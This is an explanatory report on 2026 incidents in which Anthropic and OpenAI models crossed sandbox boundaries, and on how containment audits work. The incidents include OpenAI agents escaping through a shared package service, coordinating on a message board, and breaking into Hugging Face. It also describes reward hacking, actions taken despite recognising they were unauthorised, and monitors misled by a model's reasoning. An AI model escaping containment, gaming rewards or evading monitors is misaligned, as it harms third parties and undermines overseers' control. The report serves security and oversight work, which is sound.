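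A second set of scenarios tested whether models would try to cross a sandbox boundary during ordinary engineering work. Mythos 5 tried to in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models, then, also try this outside hacking exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed problems this severe in any model. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When METR questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, an early version of that model had already caused the January incident, but no one knew. Anthropic has added the new scenarios to its standard tests but expects that other gaps remain.

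The investigation also found a questionable training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that it could not legitimately complete, and was rewarded for accepting this. The other was trained without those tasks and was also discouraged from asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still doesn't know the root cause of the problem.

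### What each assessment would have missed

A containment audit before the first run could have prevented all four incidents. The auditor would only have had to try an outside connection from a test machine and would not have needed to know anything about the models. But an investigation that stopped at the open connection would probably have reached the same conclusion Anthropic did in July and left Mythos 5's tendencies unexamined. Those tendencies also matter when internet access is intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the AISI test of the same model, where access was intended and correcting a setting would not have helped.

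An investigation of alignment alone would instead have missed the containment failure. It could have led to better training, but models with a severe-harm rate of around 30% in the replication would have returned to an environment still open to the internet. Investigators could also have misjudged the early Opus 4.6, because the transcript shows that the model tried to stop, but they would have had to inspect the harness to learn why it couldn't.

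Some weaknesses appear only when somebody examines the model and the checks on it together. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's biased reasoning, though not intended to deceive, led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

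Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have refused only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the classifier was instructed not to block normal capture-the-flag activity and the attack looked like an ordinary exercise. The filters against hacking in Anthropic's products would have blocked all three incidents, but Anthropic can't use them in hacking tests because they would block the tests too.

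### The October report

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

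The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says their effects were minimal. It doesn't name the organisations and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since ended live web access in its internal evaluations. This keeps models under test away from other people's websites, whatever the models' tendencies. It doesn't by itself protect those websites from agents that Anthropic's staff use in their daily work, and some of the October cases came from such use. Tests that use only simulated websites are also less realistic, which gives a model more reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. The incidents showed how much harm a model may do when it believes this.

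### Anthropic as its own investigator

Much of this evidence could only have come from the developer, because outsiders can't search 481 million internal transcripts, replay an unreleased model or compare two versions of Mythos 5 from training. Anthropic also published corrections that made it look worse. The number of incidents rose from three to four and the number of runs from six to seven, the earliest date moved from April to January, and the research model turned out to have stopped at least partly by luck. These corrections make the September assessment more credible, but they also show how unreliable the first account was, even though Anthropic wrote it in good faith and with full access to the data.

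That first account was also more comfortable for Anthropic, which sells the models, because a faulty test environment is easier to fix than a reckless model. The later assessment still depends on Anthropic's own choices. Its researchers decided which moments to replay and which edits to make, and they relied heavily on language models to grade the results, which were too numerous for people to check by hand. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and they studied the January incident in much less depth than the other three. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can test its reading of that run, but in July, to protect the organisations involved, it withheld the transcripts of the other incidents known at the time.

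An independent review could settle some of these doubts. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement was to run for eight weeks initially, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

Two other METR publications on Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's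 research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot see most of the best evidence for those conclusions.

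## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the dispute over what failed

Unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, which used an internet connection that was open by mistake, OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and found a way to get one. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, they left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see this as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) describes a smaller precedent, in which developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. Since July, security specialists and alignment researchers have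 disagreed about whether the bigger problem was the sandbox or the agents' motives.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI runs training and tests in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents inside often need software packages (ready-made components that programmers build on), so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, and many sandboxes shared it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

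| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | One agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, which created a message board. | No known response |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access. |
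| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. | After an alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory crash. | OpenAI discovered the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. |
| July 8 | Agents got online again and set up a new message board. | No known response |
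| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party on July 16. |
| July 19–20 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. |

The agents started the message board without hacking anything, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages and that also let them leave files for one another. But to get online through Artifactory, they had to exploit flaws in it. During the rebuild, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential and blocked the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8 an agent was online again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

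At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator control of a server cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model that it never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

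OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking, as Anthropic and AISI did for their own tests. But OpenAI also ran its tests without the automatic reviewer and detailed system prompts used in its products, and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. That is harder to justify, since a monitor that only alerts staff needn't affect a model's score.

### What the agents were after

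The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of these tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore much more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

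ExploitGym had said some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI describes the main motive as reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. But most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they could work out from public code. They had also read a public description of the scoring that required agents to have exploited the intended flaw, so they believed the flag alone was not enough and kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check for this, so the further attacks couldn't have raised their scores.

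Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the intrusion. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and swap the surveillance footage that could expose them. Her team had six days at OpenAI to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and focused on July 7 to 13. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but Cotra says they can't confirm this.

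Observers disagreed early on about whether the models knew they were doing something wrong. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay for Foreign Policy, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the model to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. He thought the model stole solutions because it didn't understand how stealing them differed from solving the puzzles. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the evaluation group Palisade Research, said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* that the models broke out and hacked another company even though they understood OpenAI didn't want them to.

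The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published in August, mostly supports Ladish's view. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated for the same reason until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its motives, as Anthropic found with its own incidents, but these agents did at least recognise that the attack might be unauthorised.

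Training had probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model repeats what worked. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

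The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board existed and the route to the internet was open. OpenAI thinks the model was more likely to use Artifactory as a message board later because it had been rewarded when it used improvised channels. If so, the weak sandbox in May and June contributed to the model's motives in July. A gap in a sandbox does lasting damage if a model is training inside it, because closing the gap doesn't undo what the model has learned.

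### The case that the sandbox failed

The simplest argument for treating the incident as a security failure is that an agent, whatever its motives, can't enter Hugging Face from a machine with no route to it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that most cybersecurity practitioners see the incident as a security failure. In their view, OpenAI failed to take basic precautions. In his essay, Schneier calls it "a major security failure" that OpenAI turned into a public relations opportunity.

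The details strongly support this view. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". The same article quotes a Financial Times report that, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, someone warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for doing nothing about the message board in May. He also says OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a flaw in the operating system that had been public for weeks.

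SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating such agents the way analysts isolate malware they run on purpose, with no path to the open internet or to credentials for working systems. It warns that blocking outbound internet traffic doesn't necessarily close every way out. OpenAI now accepts this, and writes in its technical report that the lack of a direct connection was not enough when the agents could reach and exploit shared services. Lampson's 1973 rule was that every program a confined program calls must be trusted or itself confined. The rule applies here because OpenAI had trusted a service that agents could take over.

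In its defence, OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described the attack as loud and the techniques as old, of the kind any capable human team would use. Both accounts can be true, because a flaw can be new even if the type of attack is decades old. OpenAI's defence is weaker for July than for May, because by July 7 it knew that agents had taken over Artifactory once and still gave them access to a rebuilt version that was connected to the internet.

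### The case that hardening will not be enough

Cotra told Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She said a company can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives, they will "try their hardest to find holes in your security". On this view, the July agents matter mainly as a warning that later ones could get past security even if engineers fix every flaw the July agents used.

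Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a finding from the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's author had expected the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, but how often and how it escaped "removed all doubt". The post concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because even innocuous features such as a display give the agent more to attack.

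The number of agents makes this worse. Suppose each agent has only a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A message board makes one agent's discovery available to all the others. An estimate of what a single agent can do in a sandbox may therefore greatly understate the risk from a large group.

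Relying on alignment instead has the same numerical problem. If better training led 99% of the 1,200 agents to refuse, about 12 would still go ahead. Some agents did refuse in July, but their refusals did not stop the attack.

Cotra's argument depends on the motives staying the same, but some evidence suggests they can change. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the software and system prompt from OpenAI's products reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for such an easy measure, but it depends on the model's compliance, and OpenAI measured it on a task it already knew to be a problem. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, expects models to pursue a goal by any available means unless training teaches them otherwise.

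Schneier is hard to place on either side. He blames OpenAI's security, but he also thinks that people can never specify a goal completely, so a clever system will always be able to satisfy it in an unwanted way. He calls attempts to control AI futile, including export controls, restricted access, kill switches and pauses in research, because freely available models are only a few months behind and anyone can run them without safeguards. His argument implies that organisations like Hugging Face will face capable agents that neither OpenAI's training nor its sandboxes can restrain, and will have to depend on their own defences. It doesn't imply that a company's own sandbox is useless, because it is about who can use powerful models.

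### Whether a tight boundary is affordable

OpenAI had accepted the risk because some tasks needed packages or web pages, and an internal package service seemed safer than letting every sandbox contact public services. According to its technical report, the controls balanced security and usefulness based on how OpenAI understood the threat at the time.

After the incident, OpenAI quickly removed Artifactory from this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections, so a much tighter boundary was technically possible, but it delayed research. By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy, moved staff to security and safety work, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some research was slowly resuming, and some still needed upgrades. OpenAI refers to significant costs but gives no figures, so outsiders can't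 tell how much came from the stricter boundary and how much from the investigation and repairs.

A tighter boundary can also make tasks impossible. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't get them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to break into Artifactory, but failed. If OpenAI closes more connections without checking which tasks depend on them, more agents will be in the same position, and training may reward any that find a way out. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It now also rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

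Cappos thinks competition leaves companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own, since a company that slows its research may lose ground to one that doesn't. Cotra proposes uniformly enforced minimum standards, so that models have no incentive to cheat on tests. Kapoor and Narayanan want to make companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how companies are run. Schneier doubts that regulation will work, because it would have to be global, and he expects the industry's money to weaken even national rules.

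### Whether capability outpaces hardening

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that existing methods of control would have prevented the incident. They also think additional spending on control is likely to do more good than the same spending on alignment. But they reject the view that companies only need to apply thirty-year-old security methods, because they think known methods will not contain more capable agents without further research. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies invest enough. Cotra warns against relying on hardening alone, so the disagreement is mainly about how long hardening will work.

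The incident can't settle that question because OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox with a serious weakness. Their success is little evidence of how they would have done against a strong one. The Trail of Bits result is better evidence of what current models can do against a common type of isolation, but it concerns an off-the-shelf product rather than a boundary designed to contain hostile agents.

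Defenders can also use the models' growing skill. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments, so that engineers can fix weaknesses before other agents find them. A developer can use its newest model for this before anyone outside has it. The method still requires engineers to fix problems quickly, sometimes in software that other companies make. It also relies on the testing model to report what it finds, which is partly a matter of alignment.

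### Several layers instead of one

OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully robust, so if one layer fails, the next should still limit the damage. It plans to restrict network access at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, isolate or replace shared services, and run high-risk code in virtual machines. It is also changing how it trains and monitors its models.

On July 9, for example, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the second layer, OpenAI's network controls, blocked the connection. The agent then got online through Artifactory, which bypassed both layers.

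Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand. But if agents manage one time in twenty to take over a service that bypasses all three, the combined protection fails at least that often. A fourth barrier would hardly help if agents could use the same service to bypass it too.

Shared services are another problem because they let agents influence each other. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a package service, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants exchange material through email or shared documents, he argues, the same conditions could produce a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one agent to the next. Each assistant could pass the instructions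 on without exceeding its own permissions.

Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a judgement it made at the start of the test. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he says that an agent can acquire new abilities during a long task, and that each change should prompt a review of its tools and of whether the task should continue. In July, for example, the agents gained more access when they found Hugging Face users' credentials in public places. A review of permissions on the first day could not have included those credentials, though it could have identified the connection through which the agents found and used them.

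### Alerts and the decision to stop

The incident also supports treating detection and response as the weakest point, though better sensors would not have corrected the decisions made at OpenAI. People there saw signs of trouble in late May, and an alert on June 27 led responders to the right test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They had enough information to stop it but judged that they didn't need to. The leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although the on-call staff had already identified it.

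Better monitoring might still have helped in July. According to OpenAI, the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what the misconduct looked like, so the monitors may do worse with an unfamiliar kind. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it in time.

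In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Another drawback of tighter security is that more false alarms will interrupt legitimate research. OpenAI is also working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, because agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

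In late September, Green writes, OpenAI announced another pause in the reinforcement learning of its latest internal model. An agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. This fits the warning that an environment with blocked internet traffic may still have other ways out. It also gives Cotra's prediction some support, since it happened after OpenAI had begun to tighten its network controls. But the company had said in August that some research systems still needed upgrades. Without details of the controls on that run, it is unclear whether the agent got past the new controls or found a place where OpenAI had not finished putting them in.

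## What a containment audit covers

A containment audit can answer questions like the one OpenAI's September pause left open. No established standard sets out what such an audit covers, but several published documents set requirements for agents' access, and together they cover most of what an auditor would need to check.

### Published requirements

The broadest official list is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, and may also apply to deployers. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", because an executive order of September 29 requires them to.

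More detailed American guidance is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the government's general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. By late October, NIST had posted an outline for predictive AI but none for agents. NCCoE, a part of NIST, is still collecting comments on *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its project on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do.

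Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside testers are more specific. They apply in full to partners that use their own sandboxes or agents to run hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. Customers who use a safeguarded model such as Claude Fable 5 aren't covered, so a shop that runs its support agent on one doesn't have to follow the rules, though many of the checks would make sense there too.

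Companies that sell agents can seek a certificate under AIUC-1, a commercial framework with third-party audits. LatticeFlow AI describes one of its controls as restricting an agent's access and actions to those that fit its context and declared objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance lists testing for unauthorised tool calls among the framework's requirements. arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that a single small company drives the framework. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares it to SOC 2, a common audit of how service companies protect their customers' data, but argues that the new certificate has yet to earn credibility.

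OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges among its top ten risks for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This goes a little further than least privilege, because an agent may need permission to pay refunds without needing the freedom to decide every refund alone.

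### Reading a setting and testing it

Under Anthropic's rules, the partner should check the sandbox in two ways before a hacking test. The partner should first have the model analyse the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then have it try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the attempt should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

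By reading the configuration, an auditor can check cases that nobody would think to test. The auditor can see at once that a firewall permits three addresses and blocks all others, while no practical number of test connections could cover the whole internet. But the settings on file may not be in force, or another rule may override them. A test shows what actually happens, though only in the case tried. In Anthropic's own hacking exercises, a single attempted connection would have revealed the mistake.

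### Tools, access and credentials

An auditor first needs a list of the agents and their tools, which can take some work to compile. Keren Katz, who co-leads OWASP's top ten project, says companies are often exposed to attacks on agents without realising that agents are running in their environments. The harness's configuration lists the tools a model can call, but the auditor also has to trace what each tool can set off. A tool that only adds a note to a customer's file may trigger an automatic email in another system. To test the list, the auditor calls each tool with harmless data and checks which systems change.

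Documentation of an agent's access describes what somebody intended at setup. Its current access may be wider, because people add permissions for a trial or an urgent job and forget to remove them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents' identities, warns that overly broad permissions persist even in organisations with modern authorisation systems, and that an agent running under an employee's account can impersonate the employee.

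The auditor takes the list of permissions from the system that enforces them and compares it with the documentation and with what the task needs. The auditor also uses the agent's own account to try something the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as opening a test record that belongs to a different customer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce the limits through authentication and authorisation. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the framework's controls include limiting an agent's data access by the user's role and preventing one customer's data from reaching another.

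Credentials need a separate check because they can work outside the agent. NIST explains that a static key to a service doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds the key can use the service, often with very broad access. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. An auditor can list each credential with its owner, scope and expiry date, and search those places for copies. The auditor can also present an expired or revoked credential to confirm that the service rejects it. NIST adds that when an agent exists only briefly, its credentials should be short-lived too.

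A list of issued credentials can miss some of an agent's access. NIST warns that agents could ask users for their passwords through a feature for requesting more information. An agent that obtained a password this way would have access that no administrator had granted, so the auditor should also check whether the agent can make such requests.

### Network routes and shared data

By default, Anthropic wants a hacking test to have no outside connection except to the model, and wants the partner to verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses where possible and a monitored gateway for any remaining traffic.

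An agent may get online through another service, as OpenAI's agents did, so reading the agent's own network settings isn't enough. The auditor also has to list the services the agent can reach and find out what those services can reach. The basic test is to try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine.

Having a model search for a way out takes longer. Anthropic advises partners to do this at length before they begin an evaluation, because it may involve thousands of runs. If a model makes 100 independent attempts to leave a sandbox and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would escape 150 times if it tried in each of 5,000 runs. After 3,000 failed attempts, the upper limit would be 0.1%, or five escapes in 5,000 runs. These limits apply only to the same model in the same sandbox.

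The US agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before an organisation relies on them. They would use AI for this only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. They also tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An auditor who assumes this has less reason to dismiss a small gap that an ordinary user would never notice.

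Separate agents can also affect each other through data they share, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. The agencies recommend discarding infrastructure after one use, where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. The auditor looks for every place where one agent or session can write and another can read, including shared folders, caches, stored memories and customer notes. A simple test is to leave a harmless marker in one session and look for it in the others. The work will require some of these channels, and for those the auditor can only record what may pass through them and who reads it.

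### Approvals, logs and stopping an agent

The approval settings should show which actions need a person's consent, who can give it and what happens if nobody answers. An auditor can test the software by requesting such an action, leaving the request unanswered and checking that the action does not go ahead.

Checking that approval software works doesn't show whether people read the requests. A deployer whose software works perfectly could still do poorly in an experiment like Anthropic's, which tested the approvers.

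Logs should record what the agent did and under whose authority. TechRepublic reports that many agents inherit credentials from people or other systems, which makes it hard to attribute their actions. The auditor finds out what the system records, how long it keeps the records and who can change or delete them. To test the log, the auditor carries out a few known actions and checks whether they all appear under the right name. People sometimes leave keys in logs, so the auditor can also look for those at this stage.

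The US agencies recommend mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. They also recommend a written policy on how to respond to particular situations, with software that enforces it automatically. An auditor can tell from the settings who can stop the agent and whether the stopping mechanism works independently of the agent. To test the mechanism, the auditor starts a long, harmless task, stops it and looks for anything that continues, such as a scheduled job or a request waiting in another system. In Anthropic's January incident, an error kept the command for ending the exercise from working. Trying the command once beforehand would have revealed the error.

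Even a working stop mechanism helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's staff did not do so in June. The agencies recommend drills, which can test whether staff make that decision as well as whether the technology works.

Both Anthropic and the agencies also want prompts to state what is in and out of scope, and Anthropic asks its testers to confirm that each task is solvable. An auditor can confirm that the prompts contain these instructions, but finding out whether the model follows them requires an alignment assessment.

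### When to repeat the checks

Anthropic has the strictest published schedule, requiring partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. The US agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment after an incident, before any agent activity resumes. They also note that a near-miss, which they define as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident, may reveal a gap in the controls. A near-miss is therefore a good reason to repeat at least the check it called into question.

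A new tool, credential or connected service changes what the agent can reach, so the auditor has to review and test the new access. A new model may find a gap that the old one missed, so the auditor has to repeat the tests in which the model tries to get out. An update to the harness can change how approvals, logs or the stop mechanism work.

Organisations can automate some of the reading. Anthropic, for example, automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. But permissions can pile up through small changes that nobody considers important enough to trigger an audit, so it also helps to audit on a fixed schedule.

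### An invented example: a support agent with a refund tool

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. According to the shop's documentation, the agent can look up the current customer's orders, email that customer and refund up to 100 dollars. A supervisor has to approve larger refunds. A second agent handles returned parcels. The auditor reads the settings of the live system and runs the tests on a copy with test customers, so no real money is paid out.

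| Item | Documents and settings | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Three tools in the documentation, four in the harness | The extra tool, left over from a trial, changes a test customer's address |
| Access | Only the current customer's orders, according to the documentation | In one customer's chat, the agent can open another customer's order |
| Refund limit | No more than 100 dollars per refund without approval | A refund of 101 dollars waits for approval, but two refunds of 100 dollars on a 120-dollar order go through |
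| Credentials | A proxy holds the payment key, which never expires | A copy of the key in an old log still works |
| Network | Connections only to the model and the shop's own systems | Attempts to reach outside addresses fail |
| Shared data | Both agents use the same customer notes | A marker from a support chat reaches the returns agent |
| Approvals | The system approves a request if nobody answers within 24 hours | A 150-dollar refund is still waiting after an hour |
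| Logs | The log keeps all refunds for a year | Test refunds appear under an account that human staff also use |
| Stopping the agent | One button stops the agent | New chats end at once, but waiting refunds continue for four minutes |

The test of the approval rule lasted only an hour, which was too short to reveal the automatic approval. The auditor found that in the settings. The documentation also described a limit on access to orders, but testing showed that the limit didn't exist.

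The refund limit works as the shop set it, yet a customer who paid 120 dollars can get back 200. The delay in stopping the agent also has a price. If the payment system processes ten refunds a minute, the shop could lose this much after somebody presses the button:

4 minutes × 10 refunds per minute × 100 dollars = 4,000 dollars

The copied key is probably the most urgent problem, because anyone who can read the old log can use the payment service without going through the agent. The shop should also quickly restrict access to orders, since one chat can expose another customer's data. Both repairs are fairly simple, but the shared notes are harder to fix because the returns agent needs some of what customers tell the support agent.

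These findings matter whatever causes an error, but the US agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker instructed the agent to take. A second refund that a customer obtained through prompt injection would therefore not count, although the shop would lose the same 80 dollars.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the shop repairs everything and a second audit finds no faults. The agent can still pay 80 dollars to a customer who isn't owed anything. If it did this in 2% of 50,000 tasks a month, the shop would lose:

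50,000 × 2% × 80 dollars = 80,000 dollars a month

All of those refunds would be within the limits. The agent could also refuse refunds that customers deserve or give them false information about their rights. The shop would have to examine the agent's decisions to find out how often it does so.

A clean result also doesn't show what the model would do with a gap the auditor missed, and it covers only the systems the auditor examined. Discussing its own incidents, Anthropic makes the related point that containment and monitoring are critical for catching dangerous actions but don't explain why a model took them.

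### Separate reviews after the OpenAI incident

After the attack on Hugging Face, some outsiders examined the security of the systems and others examined the agents' behaviour. CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the intrusion. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both of METR, studied the agents with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The three researchers concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13, a tenth of the 70 days from the agents' first note in the package service to the end of the tests. That week suited a study of motives because it included the attack on Hugging Face. But it left out most of OpenAI's earlier chances to intervene, as well as the later break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster.

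Axios reports that the researchers had only six days and relied so heavily on AI that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". More time would probably have given them a better account of the agents' motives, but that account still couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's rebuilt environment was secure. Someone has to test the new limits to find that out, because reconstructing an intrusion only examines the limits that failed.

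### Risk reports that combine both questions

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the two kinds of evidence into one judgement. The report, from April, concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which newer models have since replaced. It starts from the observation that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that such an attempt succeeds

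Anthropic judged the chance of an attempt from its alignment tests, records from training, internal trial use and experience with earlier models. It judged the chance of success by examining how its monitoring and security worked and how much of the model's activity they covered. It published no figure for either, concluding only that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

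Anthropic reached that conclusion even though it also considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, because the model was better at getting round restrictions and people gave it more independence. An alignment assessment alone would have suggested that the risk had fallen. Anthropic also examined six ways the model might cause serious harm, such as undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company, and couldn't rule out any of them based on the model's limited access alone.

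The two chances are not independent, so multiplying separate estimates of them would be a mistake. If reviewers put each at 1%, multiplying gives a risk of one in 10,000. But a model that can hide bad intentions from an alignment test may also be good at hiding its actions from a monitor. If the models that make an attempt succeed half the time, the risk is one in 200, which is 50 times as high. Both halves of Anthropic's assessment use its tests of how well the model can act covertly, which partly accounts for this dependence.

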